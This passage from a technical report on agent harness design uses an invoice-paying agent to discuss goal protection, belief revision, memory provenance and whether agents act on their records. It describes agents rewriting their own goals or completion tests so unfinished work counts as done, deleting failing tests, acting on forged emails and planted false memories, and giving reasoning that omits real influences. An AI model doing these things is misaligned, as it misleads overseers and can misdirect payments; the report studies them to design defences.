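On 17 game tasks from WeaveBench, the harness helped mainly where the ordinary agent had failed almost completely. Qwen's scores on six tasks rose from 0.04 or less to between 0.30 and 0.92, but scores on six others fell, mostly by small amounts. Token use tripled with Qwen and fell by about a third with Claude, probably because a stronger model satisfies each contract in fewer attempts.

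An audit also uses actions. Luo and colleagues found that PoS outscored LongHorizon-Harness and other alternatives, but they counted every check the auditor made in the environment toward the same limit as the executor's actions. This is reasonable if actions are scarce, though it disadvantages a method that depends on checking.

### A plan record for the invoice agent

The invoice agent's plan, P1, was a single entry with three steps. Below, each step has its own entry. The agent paid invoice 1042 and found the payment in the ledger (event 8). An email then arrived with a new bank account for Northgate (event 9), and the agent changed its plan in response (event 10).

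| Entry | Content | Set by | Depends on | Completion test | Status | Reason for last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Pay the approved supplier invoices due in March | Finance manager (event 1) | | The ledger shows exactly one payment for each | Open | |
| P1.1 | Pay invoice 1042 | Agent, for G1 (event 6) | B2 | The ledger shows $1,850 to Hale Couriers | Done (event 8) | Payment found in ledger |
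| P1.2 | Confirm Northgate's bank account | Agent, for G1 (event 10) | | Northgate confirms it through the contact in the supplier register | In progress | Email gives a different account (event 9) |
| P1.3 | Ask the manager about invoice 1041 | Agent, for G1 (event 6) | B1, P1.2 | Her reply approves the amount and the account | Waiting | She should see the confirmed account (event 10) |
| P1.4 | Pay invoice 1041 if she agrees | Agent, for G1 (event 6) | B4, P1.3 | The ledger shows one payment of $7,200 to the approved account | Waiting | |

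The completion tests check the ledger or another person's reply, so the agent can't pass them just by writing that it has finished. The test for G1 also catches double payments, which a test for "at least one payment" would miss. Because P1.4 depends on B4, the agent would stop the payment if it learned that a colleague had already paid the invoice, even after the manager had approved it.

The last column makes the plan auditable. An accountant can use the event number to find the email and decide whether the agent was right to delay a bill due on 14 March.

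### Who may change a goal

The agent needs to be able to change its own steps. If it couldn't have added P1.2, it would have had to ignore the email or give up on the invoice. The harness can let the agent add, reorder and drop steps as long as the agent gives a reason and the log keeps the earlier version.

G1 needs stronger protection because it is the standard for judging the agent's work. An agent that can rewrite its goal can make the goal match whatever it has done. If invoice 1041 caused problems, the agent could narrow G1 to "pay the approved invoices under $5,000" and mark it as done. A coding agent that deletes a failing test from its feature list does the same thing. This can happen without any intent to deceive, such as when a model tidying its records shortens a goal and loses part of it. The agent should not be able to change G1's completion test either, because weakening the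 test has the same effect as narrowing the goal.

Goals and plan steps also end differently. If the manager withdraws G1, every step that serves it should lapse, including P1.2, which the agent invented. If a step fails, G1 stays open, and the agent has to find another way or tell the manager that it can't achieve the goal.

Some entries mix the user's request with the model's interpretation of it. Anthropic's planner expanded a one-sentence request for a game maker into 16 features, including an AI-assisted level designer that the request hadn't mentioned. If later sessions are not allowed to change such a list, the model's guess about what the user wants becomes as binding as the request itself. The record should keep the user's exact words separate from the model's interpretation, and the user should be able to correct the interpretation before the harness locks it. LongHorizon-Harness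 gives the original request to all three roles in every round, which at least lets the manager check its list of requirements against that request.

Prompt instructions are a weak way to enforce these restrictions. In July 2026, Anthropic advised developers in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* to rely less on fixed rules in prompts and more on the model's judgment, but a limit on who may edit a goal should not depend on judgment. The harness can enforce this limit by giving the agent a tool for editing steps but none for editing goals. The standing constraint C1 needs the same protection, in addition to being pinned in the prompt. If the agent can also run commands on the computer that holds the store, the file has to be somewhere those commands can't reach. Otherwise the agent could change G1 directly.

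A stricter policy would also require approval for changes to the plan. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), the user and the system agree on a plan before work starts, and any new plan needs the user's approval. This gives the user more control, but an agent that replans several times an hour would constantly interrupt her, and she might start approving plans without reading them. If the harness asks her only about changes to goals and constraints, she has fewer decisions to make and more reason to take each one seriously. However, the agent can then add harmful steps that the constraints don't cover. C1 covers payments above $5,000, but it would not stop the agent from adding a step that emails the company's bank details to whoever sent the message about Northgate's new account.

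## How should a stored belief change when new evidence contradicts it?

The email to the invoice agent lists a bank account ending in 8846 for Northgate Paper. Entry B3, which came from the supplier register, lists one ending in 3310. The store could keep both numbers, replace one with the other or mark the question as open, and any of these can be a mistake. Logicians and computer scientists worked out careful answers to this kind of problem between 1979 and 1986, but many stores for language-model agents don't use them.

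### Giving up a belief before accepting its opposite

In *On the Logic of Theory Change*, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (1985) defined three operations on a set of beliefs $K$ that includes everything that follows logically from its members. Their theory is called AGM, after their initials.

- Expansion, $K + p$, adds the claim $p$ and its consequences without checking for conflicts.
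- Contraction, $K \div p$, removes enough beliefs that $p$ no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and keeps the whole set consistent.

The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, builds revision from the other two:

$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To accept $p$, the agent first gives up not-$p$ and then adds $p$. If it skips the first step, its belief set contains a contradiction, and in classical logic every claim follows from a contradiction. A language model with two conflicting account numbers in its store may pay into either one, though it won't infer every claim from the conflict.

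Removing a belief, or contraction, can also require removing other beliefs that imply it. Suppose the agent believes that an email giving account number 8846 came from Northgate's accounts office, and that any account number from that office is right. These beliefs imply that 8846 is right. Northgate's contact then says on the phone that the account isn't theirs. If the agent deletes only "8846 is right", the other two beliefs still imply it, so the agent has to drop one of them as well. The first is wrong if the email is a forgery, and the second is wrong if the email is genuine but contains a typing error. Dropping either restores consistency, so logic alone doesn't determine which to drop, but the choice matters because the finance manager would respond very differently to a forgery than to a typing error.

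AGM leaves this choice to a selection function, which picks among the largest sets of beliefs that no longer imply the unwanted claim. Gärdenfors and Makinson later ranked beliefs by "entrenchment", with the agent giving up the least entrenched first. Either way, the preference has to come from outside logic, and in an agent's store it can come from provenance. For example, the sender's name on an email is easy to fake, so the agent should give up the belief based on it before a belief based on the register.

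The theory also assumes that the agent accepts every new claim it revises by. A harness that applied revision to each incoming email would replace 3310 with 8846 at once, and the result would be consistent. The Levi identity covers only how to revise beliefs once a claim is accepted, so the agent needs a separate way to decide which claims to accept.

### Beliefs that list their supports

*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a program that stores each belief with its justifications. A justification lists other beliefs that must be "in" (currently held) and may also list beliefs that must be "out" (not currently held). A belief is in if at least one of its justifications is satisfied. Beliefs that go out stay in the store, so the program can bring them back in later.

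Suppose the invoice agent receives a second email, apparently from Northgate's contact, confirming the new account. The agent accepts it as verification, and the manager approves a payment to 8846. She then phones Northgate and learns that nobody there sent the email.

| Entry | Content | In when | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B5 | The confirming email came from Northgate's contact | No evidence against it | In | Out |
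| B6 | The account ending in 8846 is verified | B5 is in | In | Out |
| B7 | The manager has approved payment to the right account | She approved 8846, and B6 is in | In | Out |
| B3 | Northgate's account ends in 3310 | The register lists it, and B6 is out | Out | In |
| B1 | Invoice 1041 is for $7,200 | The invoice tool returned it | In | In |

Once B5 goes out, ordinary code can work out the remaining changes. B6 has no other justification, so it goes out, and B7 goes out as a result. B3 comes back because only B6 was keeping it out. B1 doesn't change because it never depended on the email. The payment step loses its approval and has to wait. If the agent had already sent the money, retracting B6 would not recover it, but the manager could see which payments had relied on that email.

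B6 would have survived if it had had a second justification, such as confirmation from the bank that the account belongs to Northgate. Another email from the same address would not have helped, because it would have been false for the same reason.

When two beliefs conflict, Doyle's program traces their justifications back to the underlying assumptions and withdraws one of them. Someone still has to choose which one, but the tracing narrows the choice to a short list.

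In *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986), Johan de Kleer labelled each belief with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. This lets a program compare several possibilities without switching beliefs in and out. The invoice agent could determine that its payment to Hale Couriers is right whether or not the Northgate email is genuine, and make that payment while holding the other payment. However, the number of possible sets doubles with each new assumption, so twenty assumptions give more than a million.

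In these older systems, the program can identify a belief's justification because it derived the belief by an explicit rule. A language model that writes "account verified" supplies no justification unless the harness requests one, and even then the model may give the wrong one. Ding and colleagues argue that a deletion should extend to everything derived from the deleted item. They point out that nothing in current agents prevents a deleted record's content from remaining in derived material, such as a summary.

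### When an old memory is worse than none

The simplest memory only adds entries. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to such a memory when the facts change. In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses a tool for a task and remembers which one worked. The accepted tool then changes without notice. The old entry still matches the task, so searches keep returning it.

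They show that a memory of this kind leaves an agent worse off than having no memory if

$$\xi\eta > b$$

Here $\xi$ is the probability that a search returns the outdated value, $\eta$ is the probability that the agent then follows it, and $b$ is the benefit from the memories that are still correct. If the search returns an old account number half the time and the agent uses it in 60% of those cases, it sends 30% of its payments to the old account, and the other memories would have to prevent more errors than that.

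TEPA, their system, gives each memory a key for its subject, such as "Northgate's bank account", and a value, such as "3310". Two memories conflict if they have the same key and different values. TEPA counts the observations that support a memory, $s$, and those that contradict it, $f$, and estimates its reliability as

$$\frac{s + 1}{s + f + 2}$$

It revokes a memory if this estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the recent success rate falls below 0.34 after at least three. The recent rate matters most after a long stable period. A memory with ten confirmations would need 25 contradictions to fall below 0.3, but two failures in the last three attempts give a recent rate of 0.33, which is low enough to revoke it. Revoked memories go to an archive, where an auditor can read them but the agent's normal searches don't find them.

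The table shows success rates after the facts had changed. "Last write wins" keeps only the newest recorded value for each key.

| Test | No memory | Append-only | Last write wins | TEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool choice, simulated | 30.9% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 95.0% |
| Tool choice, real files | 29.8% | 20.3% | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| User preferences | 83.7% | 13.8% | Not given | 87.2% |
| Updated facts | Not given | 58.3% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

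Last-write-wins failed the tool tests because it recorded only successes there, so repeated failures never displaced the old tool. In tests where the agent received each new fact explicitly, last-write-wins did exactly as well as TEPA. Replacing the old value under the same key is therefore enough for something like an invoice amount that a tool returns directly. Counting helps when the agent has to infer from its own failures that something has changed.

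Only the test of updated facts used a language model. The other tests used fixed programs as the agent, so they measure how the update rules behave but not how often a real model would follow an outdated memory. On user preferences, the version of TEPA in the table, which also tries out new memories before using them, did not do significantly better overall than no memory. TEPA also answered only 4% of questions that required linking several facts.

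A bigger limitation for the invoice agent is that TEPA's entries have no field for their source. Three emails from one forger would count as three contradictions of B3 and could lead TEPA to revoke the correct account number.

### How a claim loses its source

Many agents have a model turn past conversations into short, lasting memories, a step called consolidation. If an email gives a new account for Northgate, the memory might read "Northgate's account ends in 8846", just as it would if the finance manager had said so herself. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this authority collapse, because consolidation keeps the claim but drops the limits on its use.

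One study used 350 pairs of conversation histories. In one history of each pair, the user states a fact or a wish. In the other, the same claim comes only from a weaker source, such as a third party's report or the assistant's own suggestion. Seven models consolidated these histories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, consolidation gave at least some claims more authority than their sources had. The one exception kept none of the claims from weaker sources.

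That count includes combinations in which the problem was rare. On average, consolidation left out 74.0% of the claims from weaker sources, while 17.8% gained authority and 8.2% kept their limits. So about two thirds of the claims that survived had lost their limits.

Zhan and colleagues gave agents a memory and a task that depended on it, such as updating a user's profile. The agent was supposed to act if the claim in memory came from the user and refrain if it came from a weaker source.

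| What the agent received | Acted without authority | Completed authorised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source described in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with an authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| Claim with the strictest label from the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |

When a memory contained only the claim, agents acted about equally often whether or not they were authorised, because they could not tell the cases apart. Describing the source in words helped only a little. Giving every memory the same label as the least trusted part of the conversation prevented most unauthorised actions, but only because the agents took almost no actions at all.

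The researchers had supplied correct labels for this test. In a complete system, a model identified the message that best supported each memory, and code assigned the label based on who wrote that message. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while the number of authorised tasks completed stayed almost unchanged (139 and 140). This is one system with one set of rules, so unauthorised actions may not fall to zero elsewhere. The design is still sensible because the model only has to find the right message and cannot decide how much authority the message has.

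The test's policy gives tool results the lowest label, which would be wrong for the invoice agent because the payment ledger is its best evidence about payments. A source's authority has to depend on what it is used for, as Zhan and colleagues stress. A calendar can establish that a time is free but not that the user wants a meeting. Similarly, the supplier register can establish which account belongs to Northgate but not whether to pay the invoice. Records of origin and authority also help protect an agent from deliberately planted memories, which can influence it long after the session in which it stored them.

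### When the source changes and the memory doesn't

A link to the source is useful only if somebody follows it. In the experiments in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026), agents inherited six one-line memories about a business and could look up the records behind two of them. According to one memory, a discount had cost the company customers and must not be used again. A newer record had withdrawn this ban, and anyone who looked up the memory's source would see both the original record and the newer one.

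Six models followed the outdated memory in 116 of 150 decisions. They looked up the memory's source in only about a fifth of runs, compared with two thirds when the memory did not mention a ban. The models nearly always followed the correction once they saw it. When the harness used one of the two lookups to fetch the right record, the number of decisions that agreed with that record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. For ten other models, it rose from 92 to 247 out of 250.

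The agents had difficulty choosing what to check. With four lookups instead of two, they found the new record 89% of the time. Printing the date of the latest record beside each memory had no clear effect. Adding a single sentence that told agents to prefer checking memories that state a limit on one of their options raised the number of correct decisions from 16 out of 150 to all 150. However, the outdated ban in this store applied to the most tempting option. In a store with dozens of valid bans, agents following the same instruction could use up every lookup on rules that had not changed.

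The effect of such instructions also depends heavily on their wording. In *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form*, a September 2026 follow-up, Claude Opus 5 checked the right record in all 40 runs when a note in the store described which kind of record to verify, but never did when the note also included the record's identifier. With Claude Fable 5.1, notes of this kind moved the final decision away from the current record.

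A harness can avoid the problem by following the links in the other direction. When a new record replaces an old one, code can flag every memory that depends on the old record, much as Doyle's program would, so the agent doesn't have to guess which memory to check. Nakayashiki notes that the results do not apply to stores that update their memories whenever a source changes.

The ban on discounts was a conclusion from evidence about customers, so better evidence could overturn it. Evidence should never remove the $5,000 limit (C1), because that limit is the manager's instruction.

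### Rewriting everything or editing one entry

A model can update a store by rewriting the whole text or by changing single entries. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a full rewrite that made an agent less accurate. The agent kept its lessons from earlier tasks in one text, which a model rewrote as the agent learned. At step 60, the text had 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the text to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent achieved without any lessons.

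One approach stores each lesson as a separate entry with an identifier and a count of how often it has helped or harmed. A model proposes new or changed entries, and ordinary code merges them into the store. Entries the model does not mention stay unchanged.

Other failures fit this explanation. In Salle and colleagues' runs, repeated summaries lost more and more of the user's rules, and DeepSeek R1's false memory in Mastermind overwrote a correct list of codes. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, suggest that constraints disappear because a model rewrites the text, not because the text gets shorter. Their evidence is Lindenbauer and colleagues' comparison of placeholders with summaries, but that study measured how many software problems agents solved, not how many constraints were kept.

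Editing entries one at a time has drawbacks too. Duplicates build up, and two entries can contradict each other for months if they have different keys. Correcting one entry leaves the entries that depend on it unchanged unless the store records the dependency. An occasional merge is therefore useful, but it should produce a proposal that lists the entries it would replace. The harness can then archive those entries and copy their supports to the new one.

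Merging trusted and untrusted material can again make a label too strict. If the merged text takes the lowest trust level of its sources, one doubtful email causes all of it to be labelled doubtful. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or recording the source of each claim.

### Limiting how far weak evidence can move a belief

Li and colleagues propose a middle course between accepting and rejecting a claim. In their design, a model proposes a change to a belief's strength, and code verifies the evidence before committing the change. The largest change that one update can make is

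$$B = \eta\, Q\,(1 - u)(1 - r)$$

$Q$ is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the evidence, including the reliability and independence of its sources. $u$ is the agent's current uncertainty about the claim, and $r$ measures pressure in the message, such as urgency or emotional language. $\eta$ sets the overall scale.

With $\eta = 1$ and $u = 0.3$, an urgent email with $Q = 0.2$ and $r = 0.6$ can change the belief by at most 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.056, even if the model proposed a change of 0.8. A call to Northgate's known contact, with $Q = 0.9$ and $r = 0, meaning no pressure, could change it by up to 0.63. Code can also accept a change in full, reject it, or hold it until someone verifies it. While a change is on hold, the agent cannot act on it or pass it to other agents.

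Under the formula, the less certain the agent is, the less any evidence can move it. This is odd, because under Bayes' rule evidence generally moves an uncertain belief more than a firm one. A slightly stronger belief also doesn't help much with an account number, because the harness has to pay into one account or the other.

The proposal has only been tested in prototypes. In the most relevant test, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini received four rounds of messages, some of which tried to mislead it through repetition or gradual changes. Without a defence, it committed 74 of 240 unsafe updates. The full system committed none and allowed all 219 legitimate updates that the agent had approved. A simple list of trusted origins let through 24 unsafe updates.

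Li and colleagues then removed two checks together. One detects whether several sources share an origin, and the other detects whether a belief has become stronger than its total evidence justifies. Without them, all 74 unsafe updates got through again. These two checks therefore explain the success, and the test provides no evidence that the limit $B$ adds anything. Li and colleagues also designed the misleading messages themselves, so the checks may work less well against problems nobody anticipated.

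### An update rule for the invoice agent

The invoice agent's store can combine the more useful parts of these designs, although nobody appears to have tested them together. The combined design starts with rules about who may write what to the store.

| Who | What they may write | Provenance required |
|---|---|---|
| Harness code | Beliefs copied from tool results | Tool call, event number and time |
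| Model | Conclusions and proposed merges | Every entry and event they rest on |
| Finance manager | Goals, constraints and corrections to beliefs | A message through a channel that only she can use |
| Suppliers and other outsiders | Nothing directly; code records what they reported | Sender, event number and time |

The harness records the source and time of every entry itself, because an email or tool result can include a false source. For this reason, Shah and Kathrotia recommend tying each result to the tool call that produced it. Code can also check that the events a model cites exist. It usually can't check that the model's conclusion follows from them, so conclusions should have a label that distinguishes them from copied facts.

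The developer also decides in advance which source has authority over each field. For example, the supplier register has authority over bank accounts and the payment ledger over payments. When new evidence arrives, the harness applies these rules:

| Situation | What the harness does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The same source returns a new value | Overwrites the entry and archives the old value | The invoice tool now gives $2,700 for invoice 1041 |
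| A source with more authority disagrees | Overwrites the entry and archives the old value | The ledger shows a payment that the agent had concluded nobody made |
| A source with less authority disagrees | Keeps the entry, records the report and flags a conflict | An email gives 8846 as Northgate's account |
| Sources with equal authority disagree | Marks the entry as disputed and asks the agent for more evidence | Two managers give different approval dates |
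| The entry passes its time limit | Marks it as unknown until the agent checks again | B4, a day after the ledger search |
| A supporting entry fails | Withdraws the entry unless it has independent support, then checks whatever rests on it | B6, after the call to Northgate |

An entry's time limit depends on how quickly the fact can change and how much harm an error would do. An invoice's due date may stay valid for weeks, but the agent should search the ledger again just before it pays. The agent's own actions can also make an entry expire. For example, B4 expires when the agent pays invoice 1041.

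The harness should raise a conflict with the manager only when something depends on it. It consults her when an irreversible action relies on a disputed or expired entry that the agent can't check itself, and notifies her when it withdraws a belief that the agent has already acted on.

Under these rules, when the email about Northgate's new account arrives, the agent keeps 3310 in B3 with a conflict flag. It holds the $7,200 payment while it contacts Northgate using the details in the register, and goes ahead with the other March invoices. If Northgate confirms the change, the person who maintains the register enters the new number, 8846, and the agent copies it into B3 at its next lookup.

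## Does the agent act on what its record says?

Even if the invoice agent's store is complete, current and well sourced, the agent may pay the wrong account. The model writes its records in one output and chooses its action in another, and nothing guarantees that the action depends on the record. B3 could state Northgate's account number accurately and have no influence on the payment. An accountant who checked only the store would then not know which account the agent would pay. DeepSeek R1 did something like this in Wordle, when it wrote down a correct belief and then worked everything out again from the history.

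### Measuring the gap between belief and action

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an agent's moves fit its beliefs in a toy world, a nine-by-nine grid where the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each prompt shows the whole current grid, and the model, gpt-oss-20b, reasons and then moves one cell. The researchers analysed 200 runs with 3,194 decisions.

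They did not read the beliefs from a written record. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from the model's activations where the agent was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also inferred from the agent's choices how much it valued each situation. The belief-action gap is the expected value that the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its estimated belief:

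$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[V(s, a')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\big[V(s, a)\big]$$

Here $b$ is the belief from the probes, $a$ is the agent's actual move, and $V(s, a)$ is the inferred value of the situation that results from making move $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the key is directly to the agent's right and a 20% chance that a wall is. Moving right is worth 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, while moving up is worth 0.3 in both. The expected value is 0.8 for moving right and 0.3 for moving up, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.5, and one that moves right has a gap of zero.

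The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning, and 0.268 after it reasoned. Judging by the probe results, the improvement did not come from a more accurate estimate of the situation, since the probes identified the agent's exact cell in 34.8% of new situations before reasoning and only 13.1% after it.

In three of the failures that the researchers examined more closely, the agent walked into a wall. When they asked the model in a separate call whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered that it was. These cases are hand-picked, and the question may have led the model to work out something it had not used when it chose its move.

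The size of the gap also depends on the inferred values, which are rough. They predicted 29.2% of the agent's moves in new situations before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while guessing among four directions would get 25%. Okcu and colleagues fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall may come from the fitting. Testing one fairly small model in a toy world can't show how often a working agent ignores its store. But the study does support the narrower claim that an agent can have the relevant information available and still act against it. So even if the accountant confirms that B3 is correct, the agent may not use it for the next payment.

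### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

Like a record, the reasoning a model writes before it acts is text, and researchers have studied its influence more closely than a record's. Okcu and colleagues took the prompt from one decision and added the start of the reasoning from another that had ended in a different move. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the other decision's move a probability of about 0.6 to 0.67 and the original move 0.13 to 0.17. Adding a single sentence in favour of the model's second choice changed its preferred move every time when the model was less than 70% sure, and in 62.5% of cases when it was at least 95% sure.

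Edits to the activations had much less effect. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that other edits might work better, but for now editing the text is a much easier way to redirect the agent.

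Text can influence an action but omit other influences on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises tests by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in which models often used a hint in the prompt to answer a question but did not mention it in their reasoning. Later work from 2025 found that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, but the comparison used only one kind of hint, a suggestion of what the user believes.

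A model may also settle on an answer long before its reasoning ends. In the grid world, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where they could identify the sentence that announced the decision, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

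An agent's stated reason for an entry can therefore be incomplete. If the invoice agent writes that it chose 3310 because the supplier register lists it, the statement may be true and may have helped determine the payment, but something else in the context may also have mattered.

### A correct record is not always enough

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested how an agent acts when its prompt contains a correct record. The agent must move unlocked log files to an archive and never touch a locked file. Messages sometimes announce that a file's lock has switched without giving the new setting, so the agent has to work out the current state from the history. They took 400 saved prompts per model and varied the text just before the agent's command. The table shows how many of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file would have broken the rule.

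| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 of 43 | 21 of 52 |
| Correct table of every file's lock and location | 32 of 101 | 20 of 128 |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 | 2 of 46 |

With the correct table, a smaller share of attempts broke the rule, but the models made so many more attempts that the number of violations hardly fell for one model and rose for the other. They often moved files that the table listed as locked. The models did not reason in the table condition, whereas most current agents would. The result still shows that giving a model the right facts doesn't ensure that it connects them to the rule.

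In another test, an out-of-date record influenced the action too much. The agent's earlier notes correctly described a file as unlocked, but an announced switch then locked it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes and in 10 without them. Reasoning reduced the errors with notes from 31 to 21. In a repeat of the reasoning condition, labelling each announcement with its place in the history reduced errors from 26 to 13, which slightly supports using event numbers in the invoice agent's store. The labels made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B.

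### Better results from a record that agents rarely follow

A record can improve results even when agents seldom do what it recommends. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had nine agents play Werewolf, a party game in which three players are secretly werewolves and the other six try to vote them out. For each agent, ordinary code estimated how likely every other player was to have each role, and updated these probabilities after claims, votes and deaths. The harness then put a summary, such as the top suspects, in the agent's prompt.

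In 200 pairs of games with matched random seeds, the good side won 20.5% of the time without the beliefs and 39.0% with them. The witch, a good player who can poison one person, also became more careful. With the beliefs, she used the poison in 11 games instead of 29, and poisoned a fellow good player in four instead of 22.

The agents' choices matched the belief record's top suspect only about 21% of the time. That figure probably understates how much the good side used the record, because it includes werewolves, who know their teammates and have reason not to vote for them. In games where only the good side had beliefs, agreement was 37%.

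Gao and colleagues do not attribute the extra wins to the content of the beliefs. If better guesses about roles were the cause, giving beliefs only to the good side should have helped it most. But the good side won 25.3% of games when only it had beliefs and 31.3% when only the werewolves had them. The comparison games also removed the beliefs but kept the instructions about using them, so the prompt without beliefs may have been unusually poor. None of the eight versions in the study gave the agents a placebo, with beliefs in the same format but the probabilities shuffled among the players. If the placebo had raised the win rate as much, the content could not have been the cause.

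Low agreement is not always a fault in the agent. The good side's beliefs often put the top suspect barely ahead of the next, and an agent may reasonably give more weight to what the players have just said. When a stronger prompt told agents to act on their top suspect, agreement rose only from 25% to 28%. The good side's win rate fell from 41.2% to 36.2%, though this could be due to chance.

### Do agents carry out a recorded plan?

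Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which coding agents fixed software bugs. The usual plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch. Their compliance score is

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

where $PPC$ is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, $POC$ is the share that it carried out in the right order, and $PPF$ falls below one if it added phases of its own. An agent that finds the code, patches it and submits the result has completed two of four phases in the right order and added none, so it scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

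Compliance with the plan varied by model. Devstral-small, a coding model, nearly always followed the phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. The two DeepSeek models left out phases or changed their order more often. On a harder benchmark that is less likely to be in the models' training data, compliance was 13% lower on average.

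A high score doesn't show that the plan caused the behaviour. When Liu and colleagues deleted the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still did much of what it had prescribed, presumably from habits learned in training. Changing the plan was more informative. When the plan put patching the code before reproducing the bug, Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first. But when the plan left out reproducing the bug, both models did so less often than with no plan, so the written plan had some influence.

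In Liu and colleagues' study, all four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and repeating the plan every five steps increased the number they fixed. Mehta and Datta's plan reminders hardly helped, but their harness also deleted most of the history. The plans in Liu and colleagues' study came from the developers' system prompt. An agent might follow its own plan more closely, since that plan would already reflect its habits, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

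Instructions that people keep in files for coding agents show a similar split. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) checked 2,053 such instructions against code that agents had submitted to public projects. The average compliance rate was 59.8%, but agents followed most instructions either almost always or almost never. An operator who knew only the average could not tell which rules the agents were ignoring.

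### Alter, swap and blank

The way to find out whether an entry matters is to change it and run the decision again. Anyone who controls the harness can do this with a copy of the store and a simulated payment tool:

| Test | Change to the store | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a belief | Northgate's account in B3 becomes 5527 | The agent pays into 5527, or notices a conflict with the register and stops |
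| Alter a constraint | The limit in C1 becomes $10,000 | The agent pays the $7,200 without asking |
| Alter an irrelevant entry | Invoice 1042 is due two days later | The payment of invoice 1041 doesn't change |
| Swap two records | Northgate and Hale Couriers exchange account numbers | Each payment goes to the other account, or the agent notices the error |
| Blank one entry | B4 is missing | The agent searches the ledger again before paying |
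| Blank the store | Every entry is missing | The agent asks what to do and pays nothing |

Because a model can choose differently each time, each test needs repeated runs with both the altered and the unaltered store. If the agent pays into 5527 in 17 of 20 altered runs and in none of 20 unaltered ones, the effect is 0.85 on a scale where 1 means the entry fully determines the action. Mouseli and Moayedi used a similar measure for their lock announcements. The effect was 0.07 for one model and 0.11 for the other without reasoning, and rose to 0.33 and 0.31 with reasoning and the earlier notes.

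A test can mislead if it changes too little. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about a lock in finished reasoning, the agent's move changed in just one pair of histories. When they swapped in the whole reasoning from a history where the file was unlocked, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases. The agent seems to have followed the conclusion in its reasoning, not the fact behind it. Similarly, if the tester changes B3 but a plan step still reads "pay $7,200 to 3310", the agent may carry out the step. *Project Ariadne* (2026) avoids this problem by replacing one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and having the agent redo everything after it. To do the same with a store, the tester would regenerate every entry that depends on the altered one.

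The old value may also remain in the conversation. If the register's reply with 3310 is still in the context window, a payment to 3310 after the change to B3 suggests the agent is using the history. Changing that copy as well would confirm this. The tester should look at the calls the agent proposes, because a gate might stop a payment the agent tried to make.

Studies of agent memory have used the same methods. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) found that altering an agent's stored memories could significantly change its answers to multiple-choice questions. The size of the effect depended heavily on the model and the subject, so a result may not hold after the model is upgraded. In *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), one agent succeeded on 79.3% of tasks with its memory, compared with 3.4% for an agent with no memory, so the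 memory clearly mattered. But the first agent also adopted planted false memories 54% of the time. Blanking a store therefore shows whether the agent depends on it, but testing whether the agent would notice a bad entry requires altering entries.

### State that the record misses

These tests can also fail because something outside the store and the visible text affects the action. The key-value cache, for example, normally adds no information to the text it was computed from, but it can affect the action when it no longer matches the current transcript. Suppose the invoice agent reads the email about account 8846, and the harness then abandons that attempt and restores the earlier transcript and store. If the serving session keeps its cache, the model still computes its next output from the email, although neither the store nor the transcript contains it.

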